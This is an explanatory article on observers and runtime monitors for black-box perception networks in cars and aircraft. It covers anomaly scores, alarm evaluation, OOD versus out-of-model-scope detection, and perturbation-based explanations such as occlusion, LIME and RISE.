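# Observers for deployed black-box models: explaining by perturbation and detecting anomalies

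## What an observer of a black-box model is

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. Automated cars use neural networks for this. The network takes a camera frame and returns a map of the same size with one class per pixel, which other software uses to work out where the car can safely go. If a carmaker buys the network from a supplier who keeps its workings secret, the carmaker can examine it only by sending in images and looking at the maps that come back. An observer is a separate module that uses the inputs and outputs of such a network to check whether the network is behaving as expected, and raises a warning when the rest of the car should not rely on the map.

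A segmentation network's output can be wrong without looking wrong. Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, trained a segmentation network on street images from German cities and then ran it on images from the United States. The network returned a complete map, with a class for every pixel, for images from both countries, but its mean intersection over union (mIoU) was 66.7% on German images that were not in its training set and 26.7% on the American ones. mIoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over all classes. Some of the fall probably comes from the American images being harder, since a network trained on American images reached only 49.0% on them, but that accounts for less than half of it.

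Objects that belong to none of the network's classes cause a similar problem. A standard segmentation network must assign every pixel to one of its training classes, and *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) shows obstacles that a network labelled as road.

The researchers could compute mIoU because they had the true class of every pixel, which nobody has while the car is driving. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that this lack of ground truth separates perception from most software that engineers monitor, where a program can measure the system's state and check it against a requirement. An observer of a perception network has to find errors indirectly.

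### Query access

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of practical safety methods for neural networks, defines a black box as a model to which one has only query access. Users can send it inputs and collect the outputs, but they cannot see its architecture or its weights, the numbers set by training. People often use the term more loosely for neural networks in general, because nobody fully understands how they arrive at their outputs. Under the strict definition, even a ten-line decision tree is a black box to a bank's customers if the bank keeps it on its own server, while a network that nobody understands is not one if anyone can download its weights. According to the survey, owners restrict access to their models for commercial, privacy or security reasons.

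*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses how to audit AI systems, ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model. But it also notes that a procedure that uses only inputs and outputs works on many systems, because it does not have to be adapted to their internals. This should hold for observers too, up to a point. If the supplier replaces the segmentation network with a new version, the carmaker's observer will still run, but someone will have to check whether its settings still suit the new network.

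Models differ in how much information their answers contain. The least informative answer is a label alone. The classifier in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) returns only 0 or 1. In the road example, a model of this kind would give the carmaker one class name per pixel.

Many models also return a score for each class they could have chosen. These scores usually come from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs (logits) into positive numbers that add up to one. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes JEV, a commercial hosted model that answers questions about a patient record by choosing from a list of permitted labels. JEV returns the chosen label, a probability for every permitted label and a confidence figure. The researchers who evaluated it had no access to its architecture or training.

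The third level provides access to the values in the hidden layers between input and output, and to the gradients, which give the change in an output for a tiny change in each input value. ODIN, a detector for unusual inputs that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan explain in their tutorial, has one step that needs only the output scores and one that needs third-level access. The first step divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, which evens out extreme scores. Anyone who has the full list of scores can do the same by raising each probability to the power of one over the constant, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The second step shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the top score, which requires the gradient. With query access one could only estimate the gradient, and that would take many extra queries.

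Terms for these levels of access vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes access to sampling probabilities and hidden activations as "grey-box", and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same for log-probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator is typically a firm that runs somebody else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights. Houben and colleagues call a model a black box even when it returns soft outputs such as logits. Checking exactly what a model returns is therefore safer than relying on these labels.

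### A monitor that needs the hidden layers

An observer of a black-box model cannot use the values inside the network, as the monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) does. That monitor is based on the assumption that the layers close to a classifier's output hold similar values for inputs of the same class. To build it, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling run the training data through the trained network and, for each class, record the values at a chosen layer for the inputs that the network classifies correctly. They group these records into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster by storing the lowest and highest value for every neuron. When the network predicts a class for a new input, the monitor rejects the prediction if the values at the chosen layer fall outside all the boxes for that class.

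Their worked example has a layer of two neurons. For one class, the training inputs produce values between 0 and 0.04 at one neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 at the other. An input that the network assigns to this class passes if its values are 0.02 and 0.35, but not if they are 0.02 and 0.50. The check takes less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, and engineers can add it to a finished network without retraining. But Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is not "black-box ready", because it needs access to the layer's values.

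They also consider a monitor that can't see the hidden layers. Rejecting a prediction whenever its softmax score falls below some value is a special case of their method, in which the monitor watches only the output layer and the box for a class runs from that value up to one. This did poorly in their experiments when the network had learned only a few of the classes in the test data, because the network tended to give extreme scores to unfamiliar inputs as well. That is fair evidence that hidden layers contain information that the scores lack, though it comes from small image classifiers. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on such monitors in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They report that different layers and methods do best on different datasets, and that there are no settled guidelines for choosing among them.

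### From a signal to a fallback

An observer starts from a signal, which is anything it can take from the model's interface. For the road network, this might be the brightness of the image, the share of pixels labeled "road" in the map, or the class scores at each pixel.

It then reduces the signal to a score. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, assume only that an observer produces a single number, the anomaly score, which measures how far an input departs from the training data. In their simplest example it is one minus the highest softmax output: if a classifier gives "car" 0.7 and every other class less, the anomaly score is 0.3. For a whole map one could average this over the pixels. The confidence figure that JEV returns is a relative of the same quantity. With K permitted labels and a highest probability of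 p, it is

$$c = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

which is 0 when all labels are equally likely and 1 when the model puts everything on one of them. With three labels and a highest probability of 0.6, c is 0.4. As long as the number of labels stays the same, c puts the answers in the same order as p does, so an observer gains nothing by using one instead of the other.

The threshold is the score at which the observer acts. Engineers choose it beforehand, using labelled data. A badly chosen threshold is easy to change, but changing it won't fix a score that does not separate good outputs from bad ones. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothes. About 4,000 of the pictures received a top probability between 0.95 and 1. An observer that accepts everything above 0.95 would accept all of those as digits, and a threshold high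 enough to reject them would also reject many real digits.

When the score crosses the threshold, the observer raises an alarm, which in most studies is a yes-or-no flag. The alarm has to come early enough to act on. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a perception module that processes ten frames a second. A car at 108 km/h travels three metres between frames, so if the observer needs twenty frames to compute its score, the car travels sixty metres before the alarm can trigger braking.

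The fallback is what the car does after an alarm. Henriksson and colleagues want the alarm to switch the software to a "safe-track", a simpler routine written without machine learning, which engineers can certify by conventional means. Ferreira and colleagues say that switching to a simpler controller is the most common idea, but doubt that it carries over easily to cameras, because if the car needs a neural network to find pedestrians, a controller without one cannot locate them. Systems that rely on cameras therefore tend to hand control to a human driver or brake hard. Handing over is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop is dangerous on a motorway. The fallback is more a part of the car than of the observer, but it determines how many needless alarms are acceptable, and therefore where to set the observer's threshold.

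### Counting alarms

Evaluating an observer means running it on data with known answers and sorting the outputs by whether they were wrong and whether the alarm went off. A segmentation map is rarely right at every pixel, so someone must first define what counts as a failure, such as an mIoU below some limit or a missed pedestrian. This table uses invented counts for 1,000 maps, 100 of which are failures.

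| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound output | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 80% (80 out of 100). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound outputs that raise one, here 5% (45 out of 900). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, name the cells of such a table by what they mean for the vehicle. The failures caught are the safety gain, the failures missed are the residual hazard, and the sound outputs thrown away are the availability cost.

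At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how rare failures are. If only one map in a hundred is a failure, the same observer, with its detection and false alarm rates unchanged, catches 80 of the 100 failures in 10,000 maps and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in seven is genuine.

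Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the observer catch more failures but also stop more sound outputs. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes the score's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting half. For example, if two failures have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound outputs have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that doesn't depend on the input and 1 for a score that ranks every failure above every sound output.

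Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax score on a classifier for small photographs. They mixed its ordinary test images with images from another collection, which the score was supposed to pick out, and obtained an AUROC of 0.857. That figure depends partly on the choice of images, because the other collection also contained animals and vehicles of the kinds that the classifier knew. The classifier also made mistakes even among the images with the very lowest anomaly scores, which the AUROC does not show. A car uses one threshold at a time, whereas the AUROC averages over all thresholds and so gives little information about performance near the one in use. Henriksson and colleagues therefore also report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

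### Model-explaining and anomaly-detecting observers

Houben and colleagues describe an observer as something that evaluates a black-box module's interface to determine whether the module behaves as expected. They divide observers into two kinds.

Model-explaining observers look for the feature of the input that is responsible for the output by altering copies of the input and querying the model again. If the road network marks a pedestrian on the map, such an observer might cover one patch of the image at a time and check whether the mark remains. If covering a puddle removes the mark, the network was probably responding to a reflection.

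Anomaly-detecting observers leave the input unchanged and compare the input or output with what was normal before. They can also examine the input and output together. In *This is not what I imagined*, Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019) generate an artificial street image from the network's map of class labels and compare it with the real image. The two should differ where the map is wrong. This needs only the camera image and the class labels, so it would work even at the most restricted level of access.

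Neither kind of observer changes the network's weights or the map it sends to the rest of the car. A model-explaining observer sends the network altered images in addition to those from the camera. An anomaly-detecting observer uses only the camera images and the network's outputs for them, so, according to the survey, it should be better suited to a running system.

The name "model-explaining" is a little too narrow for this category. Houben and colleagues mention that a drastic change in the output after a slight change in the input can be a sign that something trivial has misled the network, but checking for this measures stability rather than explaining the model. Ferreira and colleagues, who sort monitors by where they take their readings, put such stability checks under the monitoring of outputs, alongside methods that never alter the input. In practice, the division depends on whether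 an observer sends altered inputs, which is easier to establish than whether it explains the model.

### Other names, and other observers

The word "observer" has an older use in control engineering, where a state observer estimates quantities inside a system that no sensor measures directly. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) describes one that computes lower and upper bounds for the state of a system that contains a neural network, such as an adaptive cruise control, and predicts one step ahead to give an alert. A state observer has a similar purpose to an observer of a black-box model, but it works from equations that describe the system, which the buyer of a black box does not have. Some researchers also use "observer networks" for small detectors that read the hidden layers of a classifier to catch manipulated inputs, but query access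 does not expose those layers.

Much of the relevant work does not use the word "observer". Henriksson and colleagues use "supervisor", Ferreira and colleagues use "safety monitor", and others use "runtime monitor". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines runtime monitors as modules that periodically evaluate the execution of a system and raise an alert at undesirable behaviour. These terms are wider than "observer" in the sense of Houben and colleagues, because they include monitors that read hidden layers. Dario and colleagues, for example, allow a monitor to read any input, internal state or output as long as it does not modify the model, and the one they use to catch the model's own errors reads the last layer before the output. A good result for a "runtime monitor" may therefore depend on access that the carmaker in the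 example does not have.

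## What an alarm should mean: misled, out of competence, or wrong

Suppose the carmaker's observer compares each camera image with the street scenes in the road network's training data. An alarm then means that the image is unusual. The network may still map an unusual image correctly, and it also makes mistakes on ordinary images, which this observer doesn't flag. Before the carmaker can count detections and false alarms, it has to decide what an alarm should mean. Researchers disagree about this, partly because networks fail in several ways.

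### How perception networks fail

A network is misled when a small or irrelevant feature of the input drives its output to a wrong value. The feature may be accidental, such as a reflection in a puddle. In an adversarial input, somebody has altered the input to make the network give a wrong output, usually with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues mention attackers who paint black lines on a road so that a network detects them as a lane. They expect such attacks to fool general-purpose monitors too, and recommend monitors made specifically for these attacks.

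A network is out of competence when it receives an input for which it has learned no reliable answer. The clearest case is an object of an unknown class. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, has no class for dogs, so a network trained on it cannot label a dog on the road correctly. Ferreira and colleagues add that the fallback in such a case should not rely on the same network for a better answer, since none of its classes fits.

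Snow, fog, dusk or a failing camera sensor changes how a scene looks without changing what is in it. In this kind of change, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. A correct mapping from inputs to labels still exists, but whether the network labels the changed inputs correctly depends on how strong the change is. Noise-reduction software or a backup sensor can sometimes help.

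Neither helps when a familiar object has unfamiliar attributes. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may miss people in winter clothes, and a network that has only seen trucks on their wheels may not recognise an overturned one. Ferreira and colleagues call this semantic shift, and suggest looking for features that stay the same, such as faces instead of whole bodies. Dario and colleagues use the term more widely, to include objects of unknown classes.

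Finally, networks make errors even on data similar to their training data. The best image classifier that Ferreira and colleagues found on a public leaderboard was right on close to 91% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photo collection. It got the remaining 9% or so wrong, although the test images came from the same source as the training images. Some of these errors may have an explanation, such as a misleading background, but often nobody can say why a network got one image wrong and a similar one right.

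### ODD, OOD and OMS

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the road network, the carmaker might specify European cities, daylight and dry weather. An observer can check much of this with a clock, a satellite receiver and a rain sensor, without analysing the image. Such checks are usually simple rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

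An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the population of inputs that the training data were drawn from. Nobody specifies where that population ends, so an observer has to estimate the boundary from the training data.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, added the term out-of-model-scope (OMS). They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right,

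$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains all possible inputs and Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. Every other input is OMS, and a perfect OMS detector raises an alarm for exactly those. For the road network, one would replace the equality with a limit such as a minimum mIoU. The scope belongs to one particular network. If the supplier retrains the network on the same data and gets different weights, the ODD and the training distribution stay as they were, but the scope will probably change.

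*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), illustrates the boundaries with a traffic-sign detector. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may not have learned the sign because few training images show it. A detector can also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. Hodge and colleagues count both gaps as OOD with respect to the model, even though they lie within the ODD. Under the definitions of Guérin and colleagues, a sign that the training data cover but the detector gets wrong is in-distribution and OMS.

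The following table crosses usual and unusual inputs with right and wrong outputs, using invented examples for the road network.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | A dry street in daylight, mapped correctly | The same kind of street, with a pedestrian missing from the map |
| Unusual input | A street in the first snow of the year, still mapped correctly | A dog on the road, labelled as a person |

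A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm for both cells in the bottom row, and a perfect OMS detector for both cells in the right-hand column. Both flag the dog and accept the correctly mapped dry street, but the OOD detector also rejects the correct map of the snowy street and accepts the map with the missing pedestrian. An ODD check can accept or reject any of these cases, depending on what the carmaker wrote down. If the ODD excludes snow, the check rejects the snowy street, but it accepts the dog because the dog is crossing a European street on a dry day.

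Adversarial inputs are hard to place in this table. Guérin and colleagues list them as a kind of OOD input, while Dario and colleagues give them as an example of errors on in-distribution data, since the altered image can look the same to a person as the original. Both agree that the output is wrong, so the OMS label is the same.

### The argument for scoring observers on errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to keep wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system. They therefore reject the common test of counting how many unusual images a detector finds in a mixture of familiar and unusual ones. Finding unusual inputs serves the monitor's purpose only to the extent that unusual inputs and wrong outputs coincide, and they give two reasons why this is often not the case.

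Networks handle some unusual inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of the original images and 80.4% of the brightened ones at the mildest of three settings. A detector that rejects every image at this setting would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

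Networks also get some familiar inputs wrong. An OOD detector that works as intended raises no alarm on these errors, which makes it dangerous in a car or an aircraft. This happens even when the only unusual inputs are objects of unknown classes, which the network always misclassifies.

Anyone who builds an OOD test set also has to make a subjective choice about where in-distribution ends. The network's accuracy was 55.2% at the next brightness setting and 37.9% at the strongest, but nothing in the images determines at which setting they stop being in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues also cite evidence that, for data as complex as images, even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images span, so only the training images are in-distribution beyond doubt. Whether an output is wrong is much less subjective, at least in classification, and anyone with labelled data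 can check it by running the network. Guérin and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect errors.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) comes to much the same conclusion but keeps the term "in-distribution", redefining it to mean the images on which the model's prediction agrees with a human's. A detector should keep those images and reject the rest. This definition is close to that of the model scope, so a reader comparing results from different papers has to check how each one defines "in-distribution".

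### What a perfect OOD detector misses

To measure how far the two tests diverge, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they had assembled the test sets and knew which images were unusual. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unusual images. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the original images, and three contained adversarial attacks. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 combinations.

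They then counted how many of the networks' errors the perfect detector caught. For new classes, its median detection rate was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the combinations. The detection rate was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision, the share of alarms that corresponded to actual errors, was 1 for new classes. It was considerably lower for the other kinds of unusual image, because the networks had classified many of those correctly.

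The figure for new classes probably overstates the value of OOD detection, because it depends on how many of the test images are unusual. Suppose the CIFAR10 network receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If there are only 100 images of new classes, which is closer to what a car meets on its usual roads, the detector catches 100 errors out of 730, or 14%.

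Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors on the 54 combinations and compared them in pairs, once by how well they found unusual images and once by how well they found errors. The results differed. For example, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues had the highest detection rate for errors but not for unusual images. A published ranking by OOD performance would therefore be a poor guide to which observer catches the most errors. The exact ranking of the six is of limited use to the carmaker, because four of them need values from inside the network. The carmaker can use only the other two, one based on the highest softmax score and one that computes a single number from all the logits.

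One of their results also applies to observers with query access. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all of the training data, as a sample of normal inputs. But networks get some of their own training images wrong (127 out of 50,000 for the CIFAR10 network), and these tend to be outliers that widen the range the monitor accepts as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple box monitor, its average detection rate rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its average precision was 0.68 in both cases. The gain is small but takes little effort, because a carmaker with labelled images can find the ones its supplier's network gets wrong by submitting them to the network.

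### Right by luck

A defender of OOD detection can reply that a correct output on a strange input may be luck. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs, the network still labelled one of a cat correctly at the strongest setting. An alarm for this image is a false alarm if alarms are meant to flag errors. But the network was wrong on about three in five images at that setting, so anyone relying on it would want a warning for every image brightened that much, even those it labelled correctly.

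Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They criticise researchers who treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing, because an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe. But a safety case assumes a particular domain of operation, and outside that domain nobody can guarantee that the system is safe, however well it performs. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) had already distinguished systems that abstain, which reject inputs they are likely to mislabel, from OOD detectors, which reject inputs from outside the source distribution because the output for them "may not be reliable".

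The reply gives a good reason to warn about the cat, but a weaker one to go back to scoring by unusualness. Over many images, about 62% of alarms are genuine for an observer that rejects everything at the strongest brightness setting, compared with about 20% for one that rejects everything at the mildest. Counting errors shows that the first observer is useful and the second is mostly a nuisance, while a test that labels all brightened images as OOD gives both a perfect score. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition of OOD that would reflect this difference, in which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This suits an observer that looks for a lasting drop in performance over a batch of images, but it cannot classify a single image.

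The reply is stronger for conditions that nobody has tested. If the carmaker has no labelled images of a sandstorm, it cannot count the network's errors in one, and an observer may have nothing to go on except that the image is unusual. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images when scoring monitors on errors, but that helps only with conditions that someone thought to include.

A detector that warns about everything unusual will raise needless alarms, because many differences do not matter for the task. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but methods based on neural networks often become very uncertain there. Hodge and colleagues want detectors that take the task into account and ignore such features.

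Hodge and colleagues point out that a component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. They want safety metrics that reflect the situation, because a plain error count gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a harmless mistake. This matters a lot for the road network, because most of its wrongly labelled pixels lie along the edges of objects, where they rarely affect driving.

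Researchers are still working on how to assess the detection of misclassified familiar inputs and out-of-distribution inputs together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that SIRC, a method intended to reject both, was evaluated on each kind separately. A car's camera delivers them mixed together, and the observer has to use the same threshold for both.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

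In their 2026 framework, Dario and colleagues, including Guérin and Delmas, combined ODD, OOD and OMS monitors in one system. Guérin and colleagues had earlier treated OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating the same monitors, but the 2026 framework treats them as two kinds of monitor. An OOD monitor may use only the input and data from other sensors. Any monitor that uses the network's outputs or internal values is an OMS monitor, because an anomaly there could come from either the input or the network's processing of it. By this rule, the softmax score, a standard baseline in OOD research, belongs to OMS monitoring.

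Their test case is a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The ODD requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a single, fully visible runway with distinctive markings. It also limits the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees. Only about 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in the training set met the position and attitude limits, which shows how easily training data can fall outside the ODD. The researchers discarded the rest before training.

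The monitors work in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the stated limits. It doesn't check the weather, because the dataset has no information about it.
2. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all of the training images.
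3. If the image passes both checks, the network looks for the runway. The OMS monitor then compares values from the network's logits layer with boxes built from correct detections in the training data, much as Henzinger and colleagues did.

Dario and colleagues tested this on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The network failed on 20.2% of the images, meaning it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or marked one that wasn't there. The paper gives the results as shares of all images. Dividing them by the shares of failures and of sound outputs gives the following rates.

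| Monitors | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The ODD and OOD monitors rejected failures hardly more often than sound outputs. A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would have done about as well, and the small differences could be due to chance. Guérin and colleagues would predict this for monitors that do not use information about what the network does with an image. The OMS monitor found about as many failures as the other two, with fewer than half the false alarms. An ODD monitor, however, is also meant to stop the system from operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

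Dario and colleagues take the results as evidence that the monitors complement each other, because each one added to the number of failures caught. This is weak evidence, since monitors that reject images at random and independently would also catch more failures together than any one of them alone. The three monitors together still missed more than half of the failures while rejecting 39% of the sound outputs.

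A second experiment used test images degraded by brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor caught many more failures on these images. At the mildest level of noise, the network failed on 31.9% of the images and the monitor caught all of these failures, but only by rejecting practically every image, including those the network had handled correctly. With medium "frosted" blur, however, it caught only about 16% of the failures, possibly because this blur changes the four measured properties less.

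The OMS monitor did badly on the degraded images. At the strongest noise level, the network failed on 81.6% of them, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those failures. Dario and colleagues explain that an OMS monitor depends on the same network that the noise disturbs, so they recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer judgements to the monitor.

They also defend the OOD monitor's many needless rejections as a precaution, which is acceptable as long as such images are rare. Rejections in fog are simpler to justify. The stated ODD excludes fog, so the system should not operate in it even if the network finds the runway. The ODD monitor had no weather sensor, and the OOD monitor partly made up for that. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many sound outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

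A buyer of a black-box runway detector could build the ODD and OOD monitors without the supplier's help, because they run before the network and use nothing from it. But the monitor that best distinguished failures from sound outputs on the undamaged images uses the network's internal features. Without access to those features, the buyer would have to look for errors in the detections, for instance by checking whether the marked runway has a plausible size and shape or jumps between frames.

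## Finding the region of an input that decides the output

The buyer of a black-box runway detector can also use a model-explaining observer. It runs the detector on altered copies of the camera image to find the responsible region, which is the part of the input whose removal changes the output most.

Researchers developed most of the methods for classifiers that return one score per class for the whole image. To use them on the road network, the carmaker must first reduce the map to a single number, such as the average "pedestrian" score over the pixels of one marked pedestrian. In the formulas below, x is the image and f_c(x) is the model's score for class c.

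Suppose a sign classifier outputs "speed limit" for a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it. An observer divides the photograph into four cells, paints one cell grey at a time and queries the classifier with each altered version. The scores in this example are invented.

| Hidden cell | "Speed limit" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Top left | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Top right | 0.81 | 0.14 |
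| Bottom left | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Bottom right (sticker) | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Hiding the sticker lowers the "speed limit" score by 0.70 and restores the answer "stop". Hiding any other cell changes the score by at most 0.04, so the bottom right cell is the responsible region. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) calls this kind of region an "evidence counterfactual", a minimal region whose removal flips the label.

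### Sliding occlusion

The table is a coarse version of a method that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to find out whether a classifier recognises an object or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a position u is the drop in the score,

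$$a(u) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus u}),$$

where $x_{\setminus u}$ is the image with the square at u. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

The attribution can be negative, as it is for the top right cell of the sign. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents a method that uses a network's gradients and feature maps, but it also tests occlusion for comparison. It notes that regions whose removal raises the score may contain evidence for a competing class. It also compares occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The best size presumably depends on the size of the evidence, which an observer does not know beforehand.

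Hiding one patch at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. Suppose the stop sign has a sticker in each of the bottom cells, and either is enough to keep the "speed limit" score at 0.80. Hiding one sticker leaves the other in view, so occlusion gives both an attribution of zero. An observer has to hide several regions at once to find them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model. For an image, it works as follows:

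1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A vector z′ of ones and zeros describes each altered copy, with 1 for a superpixel that stays and 0 for one that turns grey.
2. Draw many such vectors at random, build the corresponding images z and query the model for f_c(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel width σ determines how quickly it falls.
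4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

The weights w are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by first selecting a fixed number of superpixels with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fitting weights for only those superpixels. They kept ten superpixels in their image examples.

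Suppose that, for the sign with one sticker, the effects of hiding cells add up. A linear model with a constant of 0.05 then exactly fits the scores for all 16 ways of hiding some, all or none of the four cells. Its weights equal the drops in the table (0.70 for the sticker's cell and 0.02, −0.01 and 0.04 for the others), so LIME and occlusion agree.

They give different results for the sign with two stickers. If the score is 0.80 while at least one sticker is visible and 0.10 otherwise, a linear fit that counts all 16 copies equally gives each sticker a weight of 0.35. But if σ is small, the copies with only one hidden cell dominate the fit, and both weights shrink towards zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME for depending on heuristic choices, including the kernel width and how it draws samples.

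Ribeiro and colleagues point out two other limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so no set of superpixels explains its answer. The same should be true of a road network that fails in fog. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model describes it well there. An observer can detect this second problem without further queries by checking how well the linear model reproduces the scores already collected.

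### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispensed with superpixels, because their boundaries may not match the regions that matter to the model. Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) multiplies the image by N random masks M₁ to M_N, which leave some parts visible and darken the rest. The importance of a pixel u is the average of the masks at that pixel, weighted by the model's score for each masked image:

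$$S(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u).$$

Here ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask. If masks contain only zeros and ones, S(u) is the model's average score over the masks that leave u visible.

Using all 16 masks on the sign with one sticker gives 0.775 for the sticker's cell and 0.435, 0.420 and 0.445 for the others. An irrelevant cell scores above zero because the sticker is visible in half of the masks that show that cell, so only the differences between values are informative. On the sign with two stickers, RISE gives each sticker's cell 0.80 and the other cells 0.625, so it finds both stickers.

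Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is on or off with equal probability, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it at random. Masking pixels individually would allow far too many possible masks, and small changes scattered over the pixels can change a network's scores considerably. In one of their examples, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, which the network may have misclassified because its training data contained few black sheep.

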